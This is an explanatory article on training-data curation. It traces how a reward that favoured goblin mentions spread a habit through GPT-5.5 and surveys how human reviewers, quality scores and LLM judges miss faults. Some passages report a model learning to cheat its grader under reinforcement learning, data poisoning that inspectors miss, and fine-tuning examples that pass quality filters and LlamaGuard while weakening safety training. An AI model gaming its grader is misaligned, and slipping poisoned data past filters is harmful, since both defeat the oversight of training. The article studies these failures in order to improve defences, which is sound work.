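| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Reusing answers reinforced the habit |

The first inference is well supported, because comparing answers to the same task rules out people asking about goblins more often as the explanation. The second is plausible, because OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions also rose without that prompt. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

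The evidence for the third is weaker. Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data shows that GPT-5.5 had examples to learn from, but not how much they contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would need to train the same model with and without those examples, and it reports no such comparison. Reinforcement learning alone could have spread the habit, because all the personalities share one set of weights.

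An experiment inspired by the goblins shows that the spread of such a habit depends on the system prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned a small model on answers that all contained "goblin", always under the same system prompt, and then tested it under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt described a particular persona, the habit hardly spread, with goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others.

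The goblin habit spread beyond the persona's prompt when the model had already learned it without any system prompt. That first round of training alone put goblins into 46.4% of answers under other prompts, and adding the persona training raised this to 68.0%. The habit may likewise have spread more easily from ChatGPT's Nerdy training because it was already present in ordinary answers. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year.

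However, these goblin tests used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may spread habits more readily. In another test, Zhao, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model learned to cheat its grader and did so in 49.8% of answers under that prompt. It cheated about as often under three other prompts, including one that told it not to.

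### Why a reviewer would approve a goblin

*ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), an article on the Apple news site TidBITS, quotes mentions of goblins from a long conversation with ChatGPT about a presentation. One answer recommends a method because "it avoids the little formatting goblins". Someone reviewing that answer for training would check whether the method works and whether the tone suits the user. If both were fine, they would have little reason to reject it, and many people would enjoy the joke. OpenAI says that a single goblin could be harmless or even charming.

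A reviewer told to reject answers that mention goblins could do so easily, but someone must first discover that the word is a problem. Reviewers may also slightly favour such words without knowing it. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recruited 400 people to choose between two versions of a research summary that were about equally long, one of which contained more of the words that a language model had begun to overuse after training. The researchers discarded careless responses, and 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the version with more of these words.

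Nobody could notice such a preference in their own decisions. Out of 100 choices, about 52 would go one way and 48 the other, which could easily be chance. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 falls outside the usual 95% margin of error only after roughly 1,700 choices. Repeated selection can still make a slightly favored habit common.

### How a harmless trait grows

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a creature metaphor. A gate admits 75% of the answers that have one and 50% of equally good answers that don't. The company trains the next model on the admitted answers, the model reproduces the mix exactly, and the process repeats. If p is the share of answers with the metaphor in round t, the share in the next round is

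$$p_{t+1} = \frac{0.75\,p_t}{0.75\,p_t + 0.5\,(1-p_t)}$$

As long as the trait is rare, this multiplies its share by about 1.5 each time. The table's last column gives the chance that someone reading 100 random answers sees at least two creatures, the minimum for suspecting a pattern.

| Rounds of selection | Answers with a creature | Chance of seeing two or more in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.5% |
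| 3 | 0.34% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.75% | 17% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 72% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 98% |

After five rounds, creatures are more than seven times as common, but the reader would probably still miss them. A program that counted the word in a million answers would find about 1,000 uses before the first round and 1,500 after it, so it could flag the increase after just one round.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses such loops mathematically. If a model trains only on its own selected outputs, the average reward rises each round and the differences in reward between its outputs shrink towards zero, so the model ends up producing only what the selection favours most. This is useful if the score measures exactly what the company wants, but the Nerdy reward also gave higher scores to something nobody had asked for.

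Companies usually train on other data as well, which can hold a trait back. In the example, suppose people write half of each training set and use the metaphor in one answer in 1,000. The model's share then levels off at about 0.2%. If people write just a quarter of the set, the share eventually reaches about 25%, because selection then multiplies the trait faster than the human-written text dilutes it.

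Selection can also help. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites research in which retraining on a model's outputs amplified bias, but also research showing that choosing outputs with a verifier can stop quality from collapsing. The result depends partly on which outputs score high enough to be kept, which the later experiments on quality thresholds examine.

### Finding a pattern nobody has named

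Counting goblins was easy once a researcher had suggested the word. To find unknown habits, a company can have an old and a new model answer the same requests, then compare how often each uses every word. Juzek and Ward did something similar, without a list of suspect words. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before the training that makes it an assistant and one from after, continue the same 9,853 research abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words before that training to 51.4 after it.

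A person still has to interpret the results. "Radar" also rose sharply, but mainly because a few abstracts were about radar and the assistant version kept to the subject. Percentages for very rare words are unreliable, because a rate of 0.6 per million in a sample of about two million words is only one or two uses. Word counts can also miss some habits, such as praising each user in different words or ending every reply with an offer of more help.

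Language models can search for that kind of pattern. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses LLM judges to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, diagnose what ChatGPT did wrong, and group similar cases. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, it ended eight replies in a row by asking whether it should continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Each question was harmless by itself, but the user eventually told it to stop.

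This method works best for habits that annoy people within a single conversation. A user who sees one goblin a week may be amused every time, so the judges would find no change in the user's mood. Random audits of approved data can help with habits that appear this rarely to each user, but only if someone also compares the results across many examples.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. A crude filter would throw away good examples, such as a fairy tale about a troll or advice on keeping pigeons off a balcony. The frog example shows that someone has to check how people use a word before banning it.

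These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, whose prompt had brought out most of the goblins. Yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding Nerdy responses. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies have little influence over a training run once it starts and may discover an unwanted behaviour only months later. Cursor's five-hour cycle makes such a mistake much easier to correct.

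When OpenAI employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed the references to goblins. OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo noted that the instruction appeared twice in the published prompt. It applied only to Codex, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblin references back. The TidBITS writer came across a goblin reference in ChatGPT after reading OpenAI's explanation, and added "don't mention goblins!" to his own settings. GPT-5.5 Instant remained in ChatGPT until 6 August, when OpenAI replaced it with newer models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

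A company could also try to stop a habit from spreading while it trains a personality. Zhao, Wu and colleagues add a penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no special instructions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)\big)\right]$$

L_task is the ordinary training loss, f_0 is the original model, f_θ is the model in training, s is the default prompt and x is a request. D_KL measures how far f_θ's probabilities have moved from f_0's. With the penalty, the share of answers with goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts but rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%, under the training prompt. Mixing in the original model's answers to ordinary requests worked about equally well. Both methods keep the new model close to the original, so they would also preserve any goblins the original already had.

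## What human inspectors catch and miss

A reviewer can approve a goblin because nobody has told her that it is a fault. Reviewers also miss faults they are looking for. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting known faults among ordinary examples, or by taking material from a source they know to be bad, and counting what the reviewers find.

### Wrong labels and hidden changes in images

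Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested how well people spot poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and used a different known attack for each dataset. The 48 inspectors came from data-labelling companies. Three inspected each dataset, and none saw more than one. They had to decide whether each image was clean and matched its label.

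| What the attack changed | Datasets | Poisoned images that inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| The label and the image | 10 | 10.8% |
| The image only | 5 | Over 86% |

An inspector can see a contradiction when an attack changes the label, such as a truck labelled as a frog. Small changes to the image alone also affect what a model learns, but an inspector who compares the image with its label finds nothing wrong, because the frog still looks like a frog and is labelled as one. The inspectors rejected less than 14% of these poisoned images, which was little better than picking images at random, since they also rejected 9.1% of the clean ones.

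At those rates, inspectors approve about 818 of the 900 clean images in a dataset that also contains 100 poisoned ones. If the attack changed both label and image, they also approve about 11 poisoned images, and the poisoned share falls from 10% to 1.3%. If it changed only the image, they approve about 86 poisoned images, and the share falls only to 9.5%.

Even 1.3% can be too much. Zeng and colleagues cite attacks that can work with one poisoned image in 10,000. Some automatic defences also need a small set of examples known to be clean, which people might be asked to pick out. When the researchers put one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones, one detector went from finding 99.95% of poisoned images to finding 3.11%. A hand-checked sample may therefore not be clean enough for such a defence.

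This test is four years old and covers one collection of small images. Chat data has no pixels to alter, but text can also influence a model in ways no reader would see in a single example. In Kongsilp's experiment, every conversation that passed the perfect gate was a real success, but the model trained on them still got worse at telecom.

### Three people and six language models check the same documents

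Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, inspected text and code from Poison Fountain, a web service that generates deliberately faulty documents for AI companies' crawlers to collect. They drew 322 documents from the roughly 2,000 downloaded in August 2026. Three team members read every document and looked for four defects: a software function that doesn't exist, misuse of a real one, a false fact, and broken logic. When the readers disagreed, the team used the majority verdict.

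Of the documents checked, 219 (68.0%) had at least one defect. Many of these read well at first. One was a fluent report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Another contained valid code with two branches swapped, so it wrote an empty value whenever there was something to save. Broken logic was the most common defect, appearing in about 60% of the documents.

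The three readers agreed with one another at 0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. The version for two raters, Cohen's kappa, is easier to follow:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of each verdict but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction for chance matters because a rater who called every document defective without reading any would have matched the team's verdict 68% of the time, but would have a kappa of 0. With this share of defective documents, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 means that pairs of the readers agreed on about 97% of the documents.

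Zhang and colleagues then gave the same written criteria to six language models and compared their verdicts with the team's.

| Model | Documents it called defective | Agreed with the team | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (261 documents only) | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
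| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

For Kimi-K2, agreement by chance would be 0.596 × 0.680 for "defective" plus 0.404 × 0.320 for "sound", or 0.53. The actual agreement was 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.57.

Three of the models flagged about the right number of documents, but not the same set as the team. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini, for example, imply that it missed about a fifth of the defective documents and rejected nearly a third of the sound ones. If a company had used it to decide which documents to admit, about 37% of those admitted would have been defective. Such a model could help estimate how common defects are in a batch, but it would do poorly at choosing which documents to keep. All six models flagged broken logic and misused functions less often than the team did. A reader can find these defects only by following the whole document. None of the six was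 among the strongest models available in late 2026, so stronger ones may do better.

High agreement doesn't prove that the three readers were right, since they could share a mistake, as BlenderBot 3's crowdworkers could. Their agreement is more reassuring here because the criteria were concrete. Whether a software function exists is a matter of fact, while careful people can disagree about whether a reply is condescending.

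The team also had working conditions that are rare for reviewers with a busy queue. They had four written criteria and a few hundred documents, each member had two colleagues who could outvote a mistake, and they knew that the source was deliberately faulty. Someone clearing an approval queue may work alone, and nearly everything she reads may be fine. Her rules may also keep changing, as one of OpenAI's contractors complained. Doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients did much worse than Zhang's team. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues had planted, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The doctors missed false statements and omissions about equally often, whereas the LLM judges tested in that paper had particular trouble with omissions.

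### Why people miss more when faults are rare

Two thirds of the Poison Fountain documents were defective. In most queues the share is far lower, and psychologists have found that rarity alone can make people miss a larger share of what they are looking for, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the original laboratory test, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% (described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one.

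Low prevalence affects experts too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, so the comparison isn't clean, but doctors would probably try harder when they believe the patients are real.

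People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists separate the two with these measures:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

H is the share of targets a person reports, and F is the share of harmless items they report. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling targets from harmless items, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to report anything.

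A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 catches 84% of the bad examples and wrongly flags 16% of the good ones. If she becomes more reluctant to flag examples and c rises to 0.8, she catches 58% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones, though her ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers were less willing to report one (c was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The shift in c was not reliably smaller for professional searchers than for novices. The true average is probably less than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

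The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Most reviewers of training data presumably get no feedback like this, so they may miss less than people did in these experiments.

Without feedback, judgement can also drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied by degrees. As one category became rarer, people began to count milder cases as belonging to it. Similarly, once the most blatant examples of flattery are gone, a reviewer might start to count an ordinary "good question" as flattery and reject answers she would have approved a month earlier. The effect of rarity may therefore depend on whether she is looking for something definite, like a card number, or judging a matter of degree.

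Nearly all this evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a letter, a weapon or a tumour, so it should be applied cautiously to text review. A radiologist may never look at the right spot, but a reviewer can read every word of a false refund rule and still approve it because she doesn't know the real one. Expecting more errors would not help her unless it prompted her to look the rule up. Even in visual search, the effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a medical task in which even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

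*Hacking The Human* reports the closest test to a review queue, an experiment in which each person handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, though at that rate each person saw only about three. A better automatic filter makes the attacks that reach people rarer, and people are then more likely to miss them, which the researchers call a prevalence paradox. A company that puts a good filter in front of its reviewers should likewise expect them to catch a smaller share of the bad examples that reach them than they did before.

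People also differ greatly in how many rare targets they find. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment in which 3 of 40 participants found none and 8 found all of them. In their own tests of 141 students, those who did well when half the images contained a target also tended to do well when a tenth did (a correlation of 0.67). A company could therefore learn something about a new reviewer by testing them on a short batch with many known faults. Students who searched longer before deciding there was no target also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). This is a reason to be wary of paying reviewers by the item, although making people wait before they answer has not stopped them from missing more targets when targets are rare.

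### Planting known faults in the queue

Airports already test their baggage screeners on the job. Software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately tells the screener if she has spotted it. Authorities use these tests mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, but the tests might also make people better at finding real targets.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In another session, the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T, raising the overall share to 25%, and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students then found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms remained rare. It made no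 clear difference whether the added displays were scattered through the session or came in a block in which half the displays contained a T.

The later experiments had two targets, the letters T and O. In the last one, four fifths of the probes contained one letter and a fifth contained the other. People found 74.4% of the real targets when probes were included and 68.7% when they weren't. For the letter that appeared in most probes, the rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other, it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, probes didn't help people find a letter that never appeared in them.

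Eye tracking showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. They didn't search more of the display when there were probes. A company that plants card numbers in its queue might therefore get reviewers who are better at finding card numbers, but it shouldn't expect them to notice unrelated problems, such as mentions of goblins.

Probes can fail even when they use the right kind of target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared probes with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram and a third settle disagreements. In the alternative, only one person did the first reading, and the time saved was spent on planted cases, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The 13 first readers who tried it, mostly students, knew about the planted cases and got feedback on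 them. When the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours, the readers found more of them, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The readers got no better at telling targets from background, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

The two results are compatible because the targets differ. A T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, so people who expect more Ts find more without reporting ones that aren't there. A blurred disc on a noisy background is ambiguous, so people who expect more discs report more, both real and imagined. Phone numbers and invented software functions are like the Ts. Flattery and condescension are more like the discs, so planting examples of them could mostly teach reviewers to reject more. If 100 of 10,000 examples are bad, reviewers with a 20% false-alarm rate would throw away 1,980 good ones.

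Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect in experiments: showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, splitting the image into two halves, and filming the searchers. Having a second person check the image has had mixed results, partly because two people often miss the same target.

Even if probes don't make reviewers more alert, they measure how much reviewers miss, which ordinary queue statistics can't show. If a reviewer misses 15 of 50 planted faults, her miss rate for faults of that kind is about 30%, give or take 13 percentage points. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of fault that the company didn't plant. The company must also remove the planted examples before training.

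### Grouping examples by where they came from

Reviewers can also cover more examples if they don't have to judge each one from scratch. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024) describes INSPECTOR, a tool for checking training texts that a program has made by altering existing ones. Such a program might delete random words from a negative film review, turning "ends up being surprisingly dull" into "up being surprising", but keep the negative label. INSPECTOR records which alteration produced each text, so a reviewer who notices one ruined by deleted words can find all the others altered the same way. It also displays scores for grammar, fluency and the likely correctness of the label, along with a language model's assessment. If a few texts from a group look fine, the reviewer can approve the whole group at once.

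Fifteen computer science students used INSPECTOR on one set of texts and a version without its aids on another, with up to 20 minutes for each set.

| | Plain version | INSPECTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: texts identified as correctly labelled | 82 | 277 |
| Film reviews: accuracy of the students' verdicts | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Hate speech: texts identified as correctly labelled | 63 | 259 |
| Hate speech: accuracy of the students' verdicts | 89.1% | 90.0% |

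The students reviewed three to four times as many texts with INSPECTOR. Their accuracy changed only slightly, possibly by chance, but they were more confident. Since their error rate stayed about the same, they presumably approved more wrong labels in total as well as more right ones.

Kang and colleagues also trained models on the texts the students had chosen and tried to fool them with altered wording. For hate speech, the attempts succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained on a random selection of the same size. For film reviews the difference was negligible, at 59% and 61%.

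Students rated grouping by alteration the most useful feature, at 4.5 out of 7, just ahead of the scores and the language model's opinions, at 4.3 each. Texts grouped this way shared a likely cause of error. Students gave only 1.9 to a feature that grouped texts by their grammar and content, such as whether they mentioned a place, because they couldn't see how it related to label quality.

Users' conversations haven't been through such alterations, but a company usually knows which model version, system prompt and product produced each answer, and which rule sent it for review. Grouping by system prompt would have put most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions together. Cursor's staff could have grouped conversations by tool error and task to see that Composer's broken tool calls were concentrated in hard tasks. It is less clear how well this would work for deliberate abuse, because a hostile user's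 conversations can share a model version and a prompt with thousands of conversations from honest users.

Approving whole groups also brings back some of the risk of automatic approval. Eleven of the fifteen students approved whole groups, typically after checking a few texts from the group. If five texts in a group of 70 are bad and a reviewer reads ten at random before approving the rest, she has about a 45% chance of missing all five.

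## What quality scores and automatic filters let through

Even when reviewers approve examples in groups, programs usually make most of the decisions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the thresholds that a team at Meta and Johns Hopkins University used to prepare user conversations for training.

### A recipe for filtering a million conversations

The team started with WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Liu and colleagues had searched for feedback. They removed non-English conversations and a widely copied template for writing image prompts, and used a language model to identify users who gave meaningful feedback.

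They kept only the users' messages and had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, write new answers. Where a user had asked for a change, the model revised its answer to match. The original and the revision became a pair for preference tuning, with the revision marked as better. Some complaints may not have fitted the new answers, because the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's.

A reward model scored both answers in each pair, and the team dropped any revision that scored lower than the original. They also applied six numerical limits. The table's last column gives examples of good data each limit could remove.

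| Limit | What it is meant to exclude | What else it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 conversations per user | People with too little history to show their preferences | A newcomer's useful correction |
| At most 100 conversations per user | Programs sending automatic requests | The keenest human users |
| At most 10 turns per conversation | Conversations that lose focus | A long but productive coding session |
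| Original answer at least 1,878 long | Unclear requests, which tend to get short answers | Clear questions with short answers |
| Original answer's reward at least −1 | Very poor answers | Serious mistakes that the user pointed out |
| Revision's reward at most 1 higher than the original's | Vague requests that can be read in several ways | Large improvements |

The paper gives no unit for the minimum length, but elsewhere it counts characters, which would make the minimum about 300 words. This rule would probably exclude the refund question from the travel company's guest, because a good answer takes one sentence.

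After training on the filtered pairs, the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers rose by 23.4 percentage points, as judged by another language model. Its average score on two standard tests rose by 17.7 points. When the pairs were not filtered, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points. Ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare filtered with unfiltered training.

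So filtering produced most of the improvement in this experiment. But Jin and colleagues switched off all the checks on pairs at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. None of the limits tests whether an answer is true.

### What a score measures

The simplest scorers are rules about length, punctuation, repeated phrases or the share of odd symbols. Others measure how typical a text is. A common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it:

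$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives token y_i. If every token has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A third kind of scorer is an LLM judge that rates qualities such as clarity or educational value, and sometimes a smaller model is trained to imitate its ratings.

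Suppose one answer promises a full refund for cancelling 24 hours ahead, and another requires 72 hours' notice. They are equally long and about equally typical, and a judge without access to the company's policy will probably rate them the same. If the policy requires 72 hours, training on the first answer teaches the model to make a false promise.

The effect of an example also depends on what the model has already learned and what else is in the training set. The hundredth copy of a correct refund answer gets the same score as the first, but the model learns much less from it. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same number of conversations from 10 people, a difference that scoring each example separately would not reveal.

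In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) tested four simple scores for training examples: total length, the length of the answer relative to the prompt, the rarity of the answer's words, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. For each score, they divided the examples into low, middle and high groups of about the same number of tokens each, and trained a separate model on each group. They then measured how well each model predicted new examples.

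Only the relative length of the answer gave consistent results across two models and two datasets: the group with high relative length did best. Similarity in meaning looked useful on one dataset, but on the other the group with middling similarity did best. That group contained 49% of the examples with the longest relative answers, and it lost its advantage when the researchers removed them. The similarity score apparently worked on the first dataset largely because it correlated with answer length.

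These were single runs on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and an LLM judge's evaluation showed little difference between the groups' answers. Necula and colleagues also warn against using answer length as a universal filter, because it would penalise short, correct answers. A score can reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did when it favoured mentions of goblins.

Some newer methods try to estimate an example's effect more directly. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) measures how much better a model predicts related examples after being shown a given one. Selecting examples this way beat existing methods when training data was limited, and harder examples tended to help less. But this measures only one kind of effect, so an example with the false refund rule could still score well if it helped the model predict other examples that repeat the rule.

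### LLM judges and ordinary errors

Because rules take very little compute, developers often apply them first and use an LLM judge only on the examples that remain. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of models for legal reasoning, took this approach and had a judge rate each remaining example from 1 to 10 on several qualities. It discarded any example with an overall or individual rating below 7.

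A judge can also approve examples automatically. In *Cookie-Bench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test of AI models from requests for web pages, about half of them from real users, and used a judge to select the requests. The judge checked each request against seven criteria. It approved those that met all seven and rejected those that failed on safety, privacy, feasibility or logical consistency. Experts decided the rest and rechecked a sample of the judge's decisions, but the paper doesn't report how many bad requests the judge had approved.

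Requiring examples to pass every criterion can exclude many good ones. If a judge wrongly failed good requests 5% of the time on each of seven criteria, independently, about 30% of good requests would fail at least one. Sending some of the failed requests to experts, as Yang and colleagues did, saves good requests that a simple cut-off would discard.

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, measured how well a language model judge finds ordinary faults in questions and answers about technical manuals. Some pairs were vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without the original text. Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those rated 10. Separately, experts read 100 pairs and found 24 badly formed ones. The judge had removed 17 of these (about 71%).

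Researchers call this share the filter's recall, which equals one minus the miss rate. With only 24 bad pairs in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. Precision is the share of rejected examples that are actually bad. Bhushan and colleagues don't report it, but it can be estimated from the share of pairs the judge removed, which was 26% for one manual and 32% for the other. At those rates, the judge would have removed about 29 of the 100 pairs the experts read, including 12 good ones, for a precision of about 59%. The share of bad pairs would have fallen from 24% to about 10%.

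They could not have raised the threshold to catch more, because it was already at the top of the scale. These faults were also fairly easy to see. A judge would probably miss more of the clear but false answers, since the models that checked the Poison Fountain documents often disagreed with human auditors about faulty logic.

Other judges have been stricter. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed 292 attempts by software tools to combine two programmers' conflicting changes. It accepted none of the roughly 110 attempts that people had judged bad, but it rejected 35% of the acceptable ones. A second version of the judge, tested on 20 other attempts, accepted two of the four bad ones. Four bad attempts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the result shows that a judge's perfect record on one set may not carry over to another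 version or set.

The way researchers choose their sample can also make recall look better than it is. *RARE* (2026) reports 89.6% recall and 57.5% precision for an LLM filter, measured on 120 items it had rejected and 120 it had accepted. People found 69 bad items among the rejected ones and 8 among the accepted ones. If the filter rejected only 100 of every 1,000 items in normal use and was equally accurate on both groups, it would catch about 58 bad items and let through 60, a recall of 49%.

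### Harmful examples with good scores

A well-written example can still do harm. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether selecting for quality protects a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. They mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,900 harmless ones from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers written by people. They scored all 2,000 with DataMan, a small model that rates text quality, and removed the lowest-scoring examples before fine-tuning a chat model.

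They repeated the test with 100 benign-looking examples in place of the harmful ones, taken from Dolly and selected by an existing method as likely to weaken safety training. They then gave each fine-tuned model 330 dangerous requests, and GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, which scored 1.13 before any fine-tuning.

| Lowest scorers removed | Overtly harmful examples left | Harm score | Benign-looking examples left | Harm score | Harm score with clean data only |
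|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4.42 | 100 | 2.35 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 30 | 3.92 | 95 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| 30% | 6 | 2.50 | 88 | 1.97 | 2.28 |
| 50% | 6 | 2.29 | 88 | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| 70% | 6 | 2.33 | 88 | 2.07 | 2.18 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.87 | 32 | 1.89 | 1.65 |

Overtly harmful examples tended to get low scores, so removing the lowest-scoring 10% of the data removed 70 of the 100 harmful examples. But the remaining 30, fewer than 2% of the training set, were enough to cause most of the damage. The harm score approached the clean-data level only when 6 or fewer were left. The two other models in the study showed much the same pattern. A filter that catches 70% of bad examples may be good enough for badly formed questions, but it gave little protection against overtly harmful examples.

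The benign-looking examples scored about as well as ordinary data, so most of them stayed until the filter removed 90% of the set. By then they made up 16% of what was left, up from 5% at the start. A stricter threshold can therefore increase the share of bad examples if they score better than average. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in one dataset, where another selection method removed harmless examples faster than overtly harmful ones.

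Li and colleagues compared gradients to find out why some well-rated examples weaken safety training. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. They averaged the gradients of known harmful examples and of safe ones, then checked which average each new example's gradient more closely resembled. Two texts can look completely different and still push the weights in similar directions. Some examples with high quality scores pushed them in much the same direction as the harmful examples did, especially in the model's lower and middle layers, which process the text first.

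This explanation is plausible, but the similarity between the gradients doesn't prove that it caused the damage. The damage was also small once the benign-looking examples were mixed with other data. Llama-2-7B's harm score rose to 3.08 when it trained on the 100 benign-looking examples alone, but with the mixtures its score was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with clean data. In the table's last row, the score was 0.22 higher than with clean data even though no overtly harmful examples were left, which gives an idea of how much the scores vary anyway. Without any filtering, training on clean data raised the score from 1.13 to 2.25, a larger increase than adding the benign-looking examples caused.

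LlamaGuard, a safety classifier Meta built to recognise harmful text, also missed all of the benign-looking examples, though it flagged 87 of the 100 overtly harmful ones. Li and colleagues also wrote examples meant to pass quality selection, and most of them did.

### Poisoned examples among ordinary contributions

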